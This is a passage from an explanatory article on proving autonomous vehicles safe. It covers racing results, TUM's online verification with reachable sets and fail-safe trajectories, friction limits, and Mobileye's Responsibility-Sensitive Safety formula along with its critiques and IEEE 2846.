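The agent's developers come from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and K2, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, both partners in Kinetiz. The Imola win doesn't prove that their method works. NTU Singapore didn't mention the agent in its announcement and credited a third partner, Alp Autonomy, with work on the driving software, including prediction and planning. Kinetiz also qualified fourth, 2.936 seconds a lap slower than Unimore, and won after the faster cars had failed or crashed. Mustafa Alp, who runs Alp Autonomy, called the software "a stable baseline" and said that the next target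 was to become the fastest as well.

### Does racing make roads safer?

People in the sport often say that racing will help improve road cars. According to Motorsport Week, the league's technical director, Nicola Palarchi, said the aim is to bring the technology to the mass car market. On a page about PoliMOVE, Politecnico di Milano calls racing software crucial to progress in production vehicles. Hoffmann and colleagues also present racing as a way to improve road safety, though they report no tests on roads.

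The best argument for the claim is that racing exposes faults that gentler tests would miss. Vibration, cold tyres and gaps in satellite coverage forced TUM to build a car that could locate itself in several independent ways. Its perception system tracked other cars up to 200 m away, and the software had to be quick because a car travelling at 70 m/s covers that distance in less than 3 seconds. The Imola crash, which happened with nobody on board either car, exposed a conflict between the two cars' safety measures that would have been hard to notice with one car on an empty track.

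Many of the methods depend on the track, however. To speed up its perception, TUM's software cut each lidar scan from 200,000 points to 4,000, partly by deleting everything outside the drivable area. On a street, that would delete a child on the pavement. The prediction method assumes that everyone wants the fastest lap, which is not true of pedestrians or of drivers heading to different destinations. The grip map took weeks of testing on one circuit. Road cars could perhaps share such a map, but they would have to keep it up to date through rain, ice and roadworks, and allow for different tyres.

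Racing also rewards different choices than road driving does. Hoffmann and colleagues value racing because it penalizes excessive caution. A team that crashes in a race loses money and track time. On the road, a little extra caution adds a few seconds to a trip, while a crash may kill someone. A team that tuned the six weights in TUM's cost function to win races would probably choose different weights for a family car, even if it kept the rest of the planner.

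According to NTU Singapore, the league puts the gap between its cars and a professional driver at about 10 seconds in 2024 and 1.58 seconds a lap in 2025. The 2025 laps were much shorter, which exaggerates the improvement, but the improvement was real. TUM's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi* gives Kvyat's best lap as 57.57 seconds and the TUM car's as 59.1, a gap of under 3 per cent. Reliability has not improved in the same way. Four of six cars finished the 2025 final, and two of five finished at Imola.

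Two races are a small sample, and Imola was a new circuit for the league, with only nine days of testing. A race is also far too short to measure safety. If all five cars had completed all 12 laps, they would have covered about 300 km in total, while a road car must go much farther than that between serious crashes.

To test the claim properly, a developer would have to compare road cars with and without one component from racing, such as TUM's grip limits or its backup positioning. Hoffmann and colleagues have published large parts of their software, including the sampling planner, so other researchers could begin that comparison without a race car.

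## Checking every plan for a safe way out: online verification in Munich

TUM's race car crashed in Abu Dhabi after its software predicted a single trajectory for the rival ahead and the rival didn't follow it. Another group at the same university, led by the computer scientist Matthias Althoff, has developed a method for road cars that doesn't rely on one prediction. While the car drives, a program works out everything that other road users could lawfully do in the next few seconds. The car may carry out a new plan only if it could still reach safety afterwards, whatever they lawfully do. Engineers call this online verification.

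Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Althoff published the method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. Pek's doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), gives the proof and the experiments in detail.

Online verification checks only the situation the car is in. A manufacturer could instead verify a fixed list of traffic scenarios before selling the car, but Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that every situation is different, and that even after grouping similar ones there would be too many to verify. Althoff and Dolan had already tried online verification on a car at Carnegie Mellon University, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014). According to Pek, Koschi and Althoff, some earlier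 online methods could reject a plan and leave the car without a safe alternative.

### Everything a road user may lawfully do

Pek calls a plan safe if it provably avoids a collision whatever other road users *legally* do. The definition is limited to legal behaviour because hardly any plan would be safe if other drivers could do anything. An oncoming car that passes 2 m away, for example, could swerve at 8 m/s² and close that distance in 0.7 seconds. Someone may still ram the car on purpose, so the guarantee is only that the car won't cause a crash itself.

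The program describes what others may do by a reachable set, which contains all the states a vehicle could get to within a given time under stated limits. If x is the vehicle's state and u its steering, throttle and braking, the set at time t is

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) in X₀, and u(τ) in U for every τ from 0 to t }

X₀ contains all the starting states that fit the sensor readings, and U contains all the permitted inputs. Computing the reachable set exactly for a realistic car takes too long, so the program replaces the car with a point that can accelerate in any direction up to some limit. The point can do everything the real car can and more, so its reachable set contains the car's, and a plan that avoids the larger set also avoids the true one.

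If acceleration is limited to a, uncertainty about position grows by ½at² over time t. At 8 m/s², that is ±4 m after one second, ±16 m after two and ±36 m after three. Sensor errors of up to 0.5 m in position and 0.5 m/s in speed would add another ±2 m after three seconds.

Traffic rules make the set smaller. Pek formalised selected articles of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. Under these rules, other drivers may not reverse in a lane, leave the road or move into a lane for oncoming traffic. They must also keep a safe distance when they follow the automated car or merge in front of it. The program allows for some speeding by other drivers, typically up to 1.2 times the limit.

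If only its acceleration is limited, a car travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the speed limit, could be anywhere from 6 to 78 m further on after three seconds. But the car may not reverse, so if it brakes at 8 m/s² it stops after 12 m and stays there. It also may not exceed 16.7 m/s, so it can travel no further than 50 m. These two rules shorten the range of possible positions from 72 m to about 37 m.

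Leaving a traffic rule out of the prediction enlarges the set of positions other drivers could reach, which makes the automated car more cautious but no less safe. If a driver breaks a rule, the program stops applying that rule to that driver. By then the stored way out may already be blocked, because the program computed it assuming the driver would obey the rule.

### Finding a way out

The program removes all predicted positions from the lanes the car may use. It then computes the car's own reachable set within the remaining space and divides that set into corridors. One corridor might lead to a stop behind a parked van, and another past it.

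Within a corridor, the program looks for a fail-safe trajectory, a plan that brings the car to safety and avoids every predicted position on the way. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) describes the method, which solves two convex optimisation problems, first for the motion along the road and then for the motion across it. As in Subosits and Gerdes's planner, convexity rules out answers that are only locally best. Solving the two problems separately saves time, but the program must then check that the car can perform both motions together.

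The trajectory must end in an invariably safe set, a set of states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, because a car that avoids a collision for five seconds may still be unable to avoid one in the sixth. The set includes standing still in a permitted place and following another car at a safe distance. The program quickly computes part of this set from two distances, one that leaves room to brake and one that leaves room to swerve into the next lane. It may therefore reject some safe states, but it won't accept an unsafe one.

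Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary lorry 20 m away. It can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 6.25 m to stop. It checks a new plan every 0.6 seconds, during which it travels 6 m. At the start, it has already verified a plan to continue for 0.6 seconds and then stop. Before those 0.6 seconds are over, the program checks whether the car may continue for another 0.6. That would leave 8 m, which is enough to stop. Continuing for a third period would leave only 2 m, so the program rejects the next plan. After 1.2 seconds the car begins the stop it has stored, and it halts 1.75 m short of the lorry.

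The planner could have been trying to drive into the lorry throughout. The car would still have stopped.

### Why safety carries over from one cycle to the next

Pek proves the guarantee by induction, showing that it holds at the start and that if it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next. The car starts in a safe state, such as parked, and its stored plan is to stay there.

Suppose the car has a valid fail-safe trajectory after some cycle. If the program verifies a new plan in the next cycle, the car has a short stretch of the planner's trajectory to follow, and then a new fail-safe trajectory. Both avoid other road users however they lawfully move, so the car is safe. If verification fails or the program runs out of time, the car follows the old fail-safe trajectory, which is still valid because the program had already allowed for whatever other road users have done since. That trajectory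 ends in a state where the car can remain safe, however long it takes to verify a new plan. The car can return to normal driving as soon as the program verifies one.

The TUM race car similarly stores an emergency trajectory to fall back on, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trouble ensuring that each plan could be followed by another feasible one.

The induction itself is sound and quite simple. How much it is worth on a road depends on its premises:

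- The car starts in a safe state.
- Other road users obey the rules in the program and accelerate no harder than it assumes.
- The sensors detect everyone who matters, their errors stay within the stated bounds, and the map is correct.
- The car can actually drive the fail-safe trajectory.
- The computer carries out the method correctly.

The second premise can fail without anyone breaking a rule. In the Munich experiments, Pek's program assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². At that rate, a person starting from a standstill moves 0.3 m in the first second, but someone who steps off the kerb and reaches a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s within that second moves about 0.7 m. With a higher limit, the car would have to slow down for many more people on the pavement.

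Pedestrians who break the rules are a harder case. One of Pek's recorded scenes shows a man who walks along the pavement looking at his phone and then crosses in front of the car. The program's rules would have excluded this crossing. The researchers removed the relevant rule for him before he stepped out, and the car slowed down in time. Pek suggests that a separate prediction program could decide when to remove a rule. The pedestrian's safety would then depend on that prediction program, which carries no guarantee.

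*Safety of autonomous vehicles* makes a related point for formal verification in general.

According to this 2023 survey, such proofs depend on a precise mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do, and no official one exists for traffic law. Benjamin Heydecker, a professor of transport studies at University College London, was also cautious in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, describing collision-free travel in "certain specified road and traffic environments".

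### Tests with a BMW and with recorded traffic

In August 2018, Pek and colleagues ran 127 tests over two days on a fenced BMW site near Munich, in weather from heavy rain to sunshine. A BMW 7-series drove at up to 15 m/s among foam cars and foam pedestrians. For safety, any other moving road users existed only in the car's software.

In some tests, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and weaved without regard to obstacles. In one, it accelerated the car to about 9.5 m/s towards a foam car. The checker allowed this for 7 seconds, until the last moment at which the car could still stop safely, and the car then braked to a halt just in front of the obstacle. In another, the car was travelling at 13.1 m/s and needed 21 m to stop at the tests' braking limit of 4 m/s². The remaining gap was shorter than that, so the car swerved into the next lane. Verification took 13 milliseconds in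 each case.

Pek also applied a more thorough version, which searches the corridors, to three scenes recorded in and around Munich: a left turn, a lane change and the man with the phone. It took 177 milliseconds on average, within the 600-millisecond planning cycle. TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020) gives the look-ahead as three to six seconds. When Pek substituted a planner that ignored all other traffic, the simulated car still waited at the junction and completed its turn. The guarantee did not ensure a comfortable ride, and the car braked at up to 6 m/s² along the way.

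The check also worked with machine learning. On a simulated motorway, a learning agent collided in nine of ten runs without the check and in none with it.

Pek's team recorded a human driver on a 17 km route in commuter traffic to find out how often the checker would intervene. The checker treated the driver's current steering and acceleration as the plan. The drive with the most interventions lasted 21 minutes, and 101 of its 6,157 checks failed. Pek examined each failure by hand.

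| Cause of the failed check | Number | Was the alarm justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the program | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find a plan | 14 | No |
| Another car drove off the map | 7 | No |

Pek concludes that interventions are rare, at under 2 per cent of checks, but they look more frequent when measured by time. The 101 failures in 21 minutes average one about every 12 seconds, although they came in clusters. More than half were false alarms. The longest would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s because another car had turned into a parking area that was missing from the map.

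Under the proof, a false alarm is safe because drivers behind have to keep their distance. On real roads many don't, as the 26 failures in the first row illustrate, so a car that brakes for no apparent reason risks being hit from behind. Adding right-of-way rules would remove a third of the failures. The program only processed recordings on this route, so the drive can't show how other drivers would have reacted to braking triggered by the checker.

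### A supervisor for race cars

In *Online Verification Enabling Approval of Driving Functions* (2021), Stahl and Diermeyer applied the idea to the planner of an autonomous race car, using a checker they call the Supervisor. Its purpose, set out in *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), is to make a car approvable even though its software changes often and includes artificial intelligence. The Supervisor tests each trajectory against a list of safety requirements, including one that rules out collisions with other cars.

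Reachable sets are hard to use on a race track because the cars are so agile. A rival that can accelerate sideways at 20 m/s² could be 10 m to either side after one second, which covers most of the width of a track, so a car that had to avoid the whole set could never overtake. Stahl and Diermeyer therefore use racing rules the way Pek uses traffic law. According to the software's documentation, *SupMod Rule Reach Sets*, the program computes each rival's reachable set, works out which rules currently apply, and removes the areas those rules forbid. A rule that a leading car must leave room for a car alongside, like the one in Abu Dhabi, would free a strip of track for overtaking.

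Such a set would have included the early braking that TUM's software failed to predict in 2024, but a team that always left room for that braking would give up some chances to try to overtake.

Stahl and Diermeyer tested the Supervisor in scenarios with deliberately inserted faults and on data from real runs, and report that it was effective and fast enough. The inserted faults can show whether it catches bad plans, and the recorded runs can show whether it would interrupt good ones, but neither shows that a car already at the handling limit can carry out the escape.

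### When the way out needs more grip than the road has

Every fail-safe trajectory depends on an assumption about friction. In the three Munich scenes, Pek's program allowed a maximum acceleration of 9.81 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of 1.0, slightly more than the usual figure for dry asphalt. The scenes were recordings, so no real car had to reach that acceleration. The hardest swerve in the physical tests reached 4.8 m/s², little more than half of what a dry road allows, although Pek describes the tests as near the physical limits.

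If the road has less grip than the proof assumes, the proof no longer applies to the car. Suppose a car travels at 13.9 m/s and has stored a plan to brake at 8 m/s², which would stop it in 12 m. On packed snow with μ = 0.3, it can brake at only 2.9 m/s², so after those 12 m it is still moving at 11 m/s (40 km/h). Replanning doesn't help much, because the program has already accepted a speed from which the car can't stop in time.

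As with the Stanford planner, the obvious remedy is to assume the lowest friction that might be present. In *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models for the Safety Verification*, Althoff and Dolan include an uncertain friction coefficient μ when they compute where the automated car may end up. This margin keeps the guarantee valid on a slippery patch, but the car has to drive more slowly everywhere. If it must always be able to stop within 25 m, it can travel at 21 m/s when μ is certainly 0.9, but only 12 m/s when μ might be 0.3.

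Pek's fail-safe planner also can't represent a drift or plan a way out of one, because it uses a kinematic model, in which the wheels roll where they point and never slide. A drifting car would first have to regain grip at the rear, and the distances that define Pek's invariably safe sets don't account for this.

Other guarantees also apply only within the tyres' friction limit. *Satisfaction of Assumption 2*, a supplement to another method based on reachable sets, describes how to confirm in advance that the tyres' slip stays below its critical values, because the method uses a linear tyre model. The checker in *Safe reinforcement learning* kept a small simulated race car on the track and within the friction limit on four test maps at up to 6 m/s, even with a planner designed as the worst case. This result is useful for racing up to the limit but does not cover a car that has already exceeded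 it.

Recent work on driving at the limit mostly adapts the plan to the car's condition without a proof of this kind. *Pushing the Performance Limits in Autonomous Racing* (2026) presents a speed planner for a driverless student race car that continuously adjusts the planned speed to the car's stability. Like planners that learn friction as they drive, it could reduce the performance wasted by a fixed safety margin, but a guarantee would also need a bound on the error in what the car has learned.

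### Testing whether the model contains the real car

The proof also assumes that the car follows its trajectory. In one of Pek's tests, the car was as much as 2.25 m from its planned position along the road. In a swerve around a simulated car that cut in, the sideways error reached 0.96 m. The BMW was 2.17 m wide and the lanes were 3.5 m, so a centred car had only 0.67 m to spare on each side. The car hit nothing, but a sideways error of 0.96 m could put it into the neighbouring lane, and the fail-safe trajectory didn't allow for that error.

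Conformance testing is the standard way to check the model against the real car. Engineers record the car's motion and check that every measured state lies inside the set that the model predicts. If one lies outside, they widen the range of disturbances in the model until the set contains it. The verification then uses the wider set.

Pek reports first results from this approach. The researchers used disturbances estimated from the test drives to build a library of 16,000 short motions, each with a precomputed set of the positions the car might really occupy. They then rebuilt two of the fail-safe trajectories from this library. The rebuilt stop stayed collision-free, but in the rebuilt swerve, some of the positions the car might occupy were beyond the edge of the road. Pek left a full solution to future work.

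Conformance testing is also weakest near the handling limit. Recorded drives provide evidence only about the surfaces, tyres and speeds they include. Well below the limit, a car behaves much the same on a slightly different surface, so a modest margin probably covers the difference. Near the limit, a small loss of grip can turn a controlled swerve into a spin, and a set wide enough to contain a spin would cover the whole road.

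Wide predictions cause trouble in ordinary driving too. If a car on a motorway can accelerate or brake at 8 m/s², its predicted position is uncertain by ±64 m after four seconds, before any rules reduce the range. Pek's method reduces the problem by verifying only the first part of each plan and adding a fairly short fail-safe trajectory, so the planner can still look ten seconds ahead. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with a coarse, very cautious prediction and refine it for as long as computing time remains. Refinement can allow a plan that the first pass rejected, but it can't help where other traffic could lawfully occupy the whole road, as may happen at a busy junction. Fixed rules for following distance avoid most of this computation.

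### Two other routes to a guarantee

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game between the car and everything that could go wrong. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest collision, negative if the car has already collided. For every state, a computer finds

V(x) = the smallest l along the way, if the car steers as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible

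If V(x) is positive, the car can stay clear whatever happens within the assumed bounds. The method can use a full tyre model, including the loss of force beyond the limit of grip, and treat friction as one of the disturbances. This makes it more suitable for driving at that limit than a method that assumes tyres never slide.

The drawback is that finding V takes a lot of computing, because it usually means solving a differential equation on a grid of states. The gravel planner described a car with six numbers, and 50 values for each would give nearly 16 billion grid points, even without other vehicles. Engineers therefore tend to compute such sets in advance, but they can't do this for every road and every arrangement of traffic. In *A safety monitoring concept for fully automated driving*, Kojchev, Klintberg and Fredriksson look for a compromise with a related technique. They compute offline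 the states from which a car can reach safety within a certain number of steps despite disturbances, then adjust the result online to current disturbances.

A control barrier function needs far less computing while the car drives. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or more in safe states, and the controller must always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger h is large, and the car may approach quickly. As h nears zero, the condition allows less and less, and at zero it forbids any further approach.

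For a car at speed v and a distance d from a wall, with braking limit a, a natural choice is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance left over after a full stop. With v = 20 m/s, a = 8 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the car may hold its speed at 45 m from the wall, where h is 20 m. At 35 m it must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 25 m at the full 8 m/s². The formula depends on friction as much as a fail-safe trajectory does. If the road allows only 5 m/s² and the car first detects the wall at 25 m, it hits the wall at about 12 m/s.

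A valid barrier function h is easy to find for avoiding a wall but hard to find for a sliding car in traffic, because in every safe state some permitted input must satisfy the barrier condition. Wang and Althoff compare barrier functions with online reachability for constraining a learning agent. The 2026 drift planner that can adjust how much it slides on request also uses barrier functions.

Limit driving may be most useful in situations these guarantees do not cover. A verified car could assume low friction in normal driving and keep the rest of its grip in reserve. If another driver then broke a rule and blocked the stored way out, a planner like Subosits and Gerdes's could use that reserve to look for another. The new manoeuvre would not be verified as safe, but the car would begin it at a speed chosen for a more slippery road. Pek names reducing the harm of collisions caused by such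 violations as future work.

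## A formula for safe distance: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The Munich checker predicts everything that other road users may lawfully do, then searches for a path that avoids them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) needs far less computing. It uses a formula to set the distance a car must keep from each of its neighbours, and a fixed response applies whenever the distance is too short. Engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They aim to prove that a car following RSS never causes a crash, as long as the model's assumptions hold.

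"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes proving safety mathematically because test driving produces evidence too slowly. It estimates that a human driver has a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and that the public would probably expect a machine to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

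### Five rules and a formula

RSS borrows its idea of responsibility from the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It has five rules:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in on others recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

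The formula for the first rule gives the smallest safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f), or zero if this is negative

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_r is the braking that the rear car counts on afterwards.
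- b_f is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car.

The rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² before it starts to brake and (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) while braking. The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance because that car also moves forward before it stops. If both cars have the same speed v and brake equally hard, and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the safe distance reduces to vρ, as in the calculation for the Imola crash.

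A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both along the road and across it. The minimum sideways distance allows for both cars veering towards each other during the response time. The proper response depends on which distance became too short last. A car that has come too close from behind must brake at b_r or harder after its response time, until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. A car that has drifted towards its neighbour must stop drifting.

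The proof works by induction, like Pek's. Two cars at a safe distance can't collide without first entering a dangerous situation, and the formula leaves enough room for the proper response when they do. The program can treat each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on acceleration. These limits never conflict on a road with parallel lanes, because no rule makes a car speed up for someone behind it, but junctions need further definitions.

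### Trading better brakes for a shorter gap

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s. The follower has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it might accelerate at 3 m/s², and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². If the follower counts on braking at 4 m/s², it needs

15 + 0.4 + 31.5²/8 − 30²/16 ≈ 83 m

If it counts on 8 m/s², it needs

15 + 0.4 + 31.5²/16 − 30²/16 ≈ 21 m

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow a larger b_r for automated cars, reasoning that they can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. The incentive to use a larger value is strong because, with cars 5 m long, a lane could carry about 4,100 cars an hour at the shorter gap and about 1,200 at the longer one.

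Now suppose the follower is 21 m behind when its tyres meet a slippery patch that the leader's tyres have missed. The leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower holds its speed for 0.5 seconds and then manages only 4 m/s². After t seconds, the gap in metres is

21.1 − 4t² + 2(t − 0.5)²

The gap reaches zero after about 2.8 seconds, when the follower is doing 21 m/s and the leader 7 m/s, so they collide at a relative speed of about 13 m/s (48 km/h). If the follower had started 83 m behind, it would have stopped 12 m short of the leader, even with the same poor grip.

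The table gives the result for other choices of b_r, again with only 4 m/s² available when the follower brakes.

| Braking the follower counts on | Gap it keeps | Relative speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 83 m | No collision |
| 5 m/s² | 58 m | 10 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 42 m | 15 m/s |
| 7 m/s² | 30 m | 16 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 21 m | 13 m/s |

The shortest gap doesn't cause the hardest impact, because the cars collide before the leader has slowed as much. But every gap that relies on the extra braking leads to a crash. A follower that kept 83 m and could brake at 8 m/s² would have 68 m to spare on a dry road, and that surplus protects it on a slippery one.

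A loss of grip that affects both cars equally does much less harm. If neither could brake harder than 4 m/s², a follower that held its speed during the response time would need a gap of only 15 m.

Setting b_r high also leads to harsher braking, because a car that gets too close to the one ahead must brake at b_r or harder. If b_r is 8 m/s², the car must brake almost as hard as a dry road allows, even if the one ahead has slowed only a little. A driver following the braking car may not be ready for this.

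### Ice, slopes and unknown brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how the formula applies on real roads. Weast worked at Intel, Mobileye's parent company, and Intel funded the research, so the critique was partly internal. In one example, which closely resembles the crash above, the lead vehicle brakes on a cleared tyre track in the snow while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

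A downhill slope further reduces how hard a car can brake, because gravity pulls the car forward and presses it less firmly onto the road. At slope angle θ, the maximum deceleration is g(μ cos θ − sin θ). On packed snow with μ = 0.3, a 10 per cent downhill slope reduces it from 2.9 to about 2.0 m/s². Bends also reduce it, because turning uses some of the tyres' grip.

These values are rarely known exactly. The following car's brakes may be hot, wet or worn, and the leader may have better tyres than usual. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap at 25 m/s for a range of braking abilities. It was about 40 m if the follower could brake at 0.6 g or more and the leader at no more than 1 g. Across all the combinations, it ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m, and always keeping the longest gap would be impractical in good weather.

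They propose dividing the conditions a car may meet into many small domains, such as flat dry road or a hill with patches of ice, each with its own limits on braking. RSS can prove a distance safe within each domain, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right one. If it hasn't, the proof fails. The car would switch to an icy domain before a bridge in near-freezing weather, without waiting to detect ice. Using separate domains is a sensible way to avoid driving everywhere as if on ice.

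Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only their final positions. Suppose that in the 30 m/s example the leader can brake at only 4 m/s² and the follower at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, since the follower would stop well short of the leader's final position. But without a gap of about 2.4 m, the follower would hit the leader while both were still braking. The 2017 proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, so it doesn't cover this case. The case matters for limit driving because a car that brakes at the limit will often brake harder than the car ahead.

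### Mobileye's reply

Mobileye's 2017 paper already offered part of an answer by allowing different parameters for wet, icy and snowy roads, but this helps only if the car knows the road's condition. Shashua (2017) wrote in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* that machines "always know their reaction time and braking power", but Koopman and colleagues' examples of worn brakes and hidden ice contradict this.

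Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, gives the fullest defence. To rule out every rear-end crash, a car would have to assume that the car ahead could brake like a race car, and it would leave such a long gap that it held up traffic. Weast therefore argues that society should agree on reasonable assumptions. If someone exceeds them, for example by braking harder than expected, the fifth rule requires the automated car to try to avoid a crash.

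This is a fair answer about the leader's brakes but not about the follower's grip. In the 30 m/s example, a follower that can really brake at 8 m/s² needs 77 m even behind a leader that stops instantly. Doubt about the follower's own braking alone raises the gap from 21 to 83 m. Weast argues that if everyone else behaves as assumed and nothing else on the car fails, only sensing failures could lead to a crash. Unnoticed ice could perhaps count as a sensing failure, but better cameras or radar wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because gentle driving reveals little about grip. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that an RSS-based controller is safe, but points out that the problem remaining after any such proof is to detect during the drive whether the proof still applies.

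### Not causing a crash and avoiding one

The RSS guarantee, like Pek's, covers only crashes the car itself would cause. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example, a car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway cannot avoid a crash if one of them steers into it.

The guarantee depends heavily on the chosen parameters. If the leader in the 30 m/s example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s², the follower, 21 m behind, still hits the stopped leader at about 9 m/s (33 km/h), despite responding exactly as RSS requires. Under the model's definitions, the leader is responsible because it braked harder than others had to expect, even if it was stopping for a child.

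Shashua rejects the idea that RSS is a way for manufacturers to escape liability. He writes that human judgement includes avoiding accidents as well as blame, and that a car with a green light is not allowed to hit one that has run a red. He also reports that his team checked 37 types of crash from US government data and found none where RSS assigned blame against common sense. However, RSS seems to do so in the case of the leader that stops for a child. Setting b_f to 10 m/s² would fix this but increase the gap to 32 m.

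### Swerving as a duty, and as a reason to follow closer

The fifth rule of RSS covers avoiding crashes that other people cause. According to Mobileye, a car may veer into the next lane and break rules about lane lines if an object suddenly appears in front of it, provided it doesn't cause another collision. Shashua adds that the car isn't allowed to exchange one crash for a milder one, because it can't judge severity reliably and might not know, for instance, that there is a baby in the other car. In slides for NIST, the US standards agency, Weast concedes that the car may have no choice if there is no free space.

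The 2017 definition of a legal evasive manoeuvre is narrower than the rule's wording suggests. It applies when another road user has failed to respond properly. The manoeuvre must avoid a collision if that road user carries on as before, and it must end at a safe distance. The car must also meet its duties to everyone else and keep its sideways acceleration below a limit set in the model.

That last condition could rule out many swerves at the handling limit. With lateral acceleration limited to 4 m/s², a 2 m sidestep at 30 m/s takes 42 m, compared with 29 m at full grip on dry asphalt, ignoring the time tyre force takes to build up. If another driver's mistake left only 35 m, a planner like Subosits and Gerdes's might find a way round, but RSS would not require the car to try it. Regulators could raise the limit, but RSS also uses it for how sharply neighbouring cars might veer during their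 response time, so all cars would have to keep further apart sideways.

In *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020) calculate a car's safe following distance on the assumption that it can swerve into a free lane or shoulder. By their calculations, this shortens the distance by up to 42 per cent at higher speeds. They prove that no cars collide if all of them keep the new distance and meet the model's assumptions, including that a car never brakes and swerves at the same time.

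This approach uses the car's ability to swerve to shorten the gap. How much it reduces safety depends on how much harder the car can still brake. With De Iaco and colleagues' parameters and comfortable braking of 4 m/s², the ordinary RSS distance at 30 m/s is about 61 m, and a 42 per cent cut would leave 35 m. If the next lane were occupied, the car would have to brake at about 5.2 m/s², which is uncomfortable but easy on dry asphalt and impossible on packed snow. They tested the swerves only in simulation, on a straight road.

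### IEEE 2846

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters, because the parameters determine what drivers may assume about one another. In April 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published an industry standard, IEEE 2846, that covers part of this. Weast chaired the group that wrote it, and IEEE (2022) names Francesca Favaro of Waymo as the acting chair who succeeded Weast.

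IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users might reasonably do, which developers must consider whatever safety model they use. An IEEE progress report (2021) lists the properties these assumptions concern, including speed, heading, braking capability and response time. The IEEE working group states that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and that compliance doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

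IEEE 2846 covers assumptions about *other* road users. In the 30 m/s example, these would include the leader's braking at 8 m/s² but not the most important number, the follower's own braking, which made the difference between 21 and 83 m. A car could apparently comply with the standard even if its assumed braking required more grip than it had.

The group is still adding to the standard. IEEE (2026) lists IEEE 3321, an April 2025 guide to applying the assumptions, and a May 2026 amendment that covers more scenarios and types of road user. In China, an industry alliance based a standard on RSS itself in 2019.

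### RSS in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye still uses RSS to govern its cars' driving decisions. On its safety page, the company sets a target of "zero events", meaning no crashes caused by those decisions, and repeats that regulators should choose the balance between safety and usefulness. Mobileye (2026) reported in September that its self-driving system accounted for more than 60 per cent of valid German permits for testing Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within set conditions.

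In March 2026, the German certification body TÜV SÜD formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system under EU rules, according to Mobileye (2026). The review looked at how the company organises its safety work, so it isn't evidence that the formula's parameters are right.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Any network delay would presumably add to the response time. In the 30 m/s example with both cars braking at 8 m/s², each extra tenth of a second adds more than 4 m to the required gap.

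Others prefer models that react more gradually than RSS. Under RSS, a follower that counts on being able to brake at 8 m/s² may cruise 22 m behind the leader, but at 20 m it must brake at 8 m/s² as soon as its response time is over. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS only as a secondary check on whether a car could have avoided a simulated crash. Its main reference is a model that brakes harder as the risk grows, which resembles human braking more closely than a switch between safe and unsafe.

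## Waymo's reconstructed crashes: testing how a car avoids collisions

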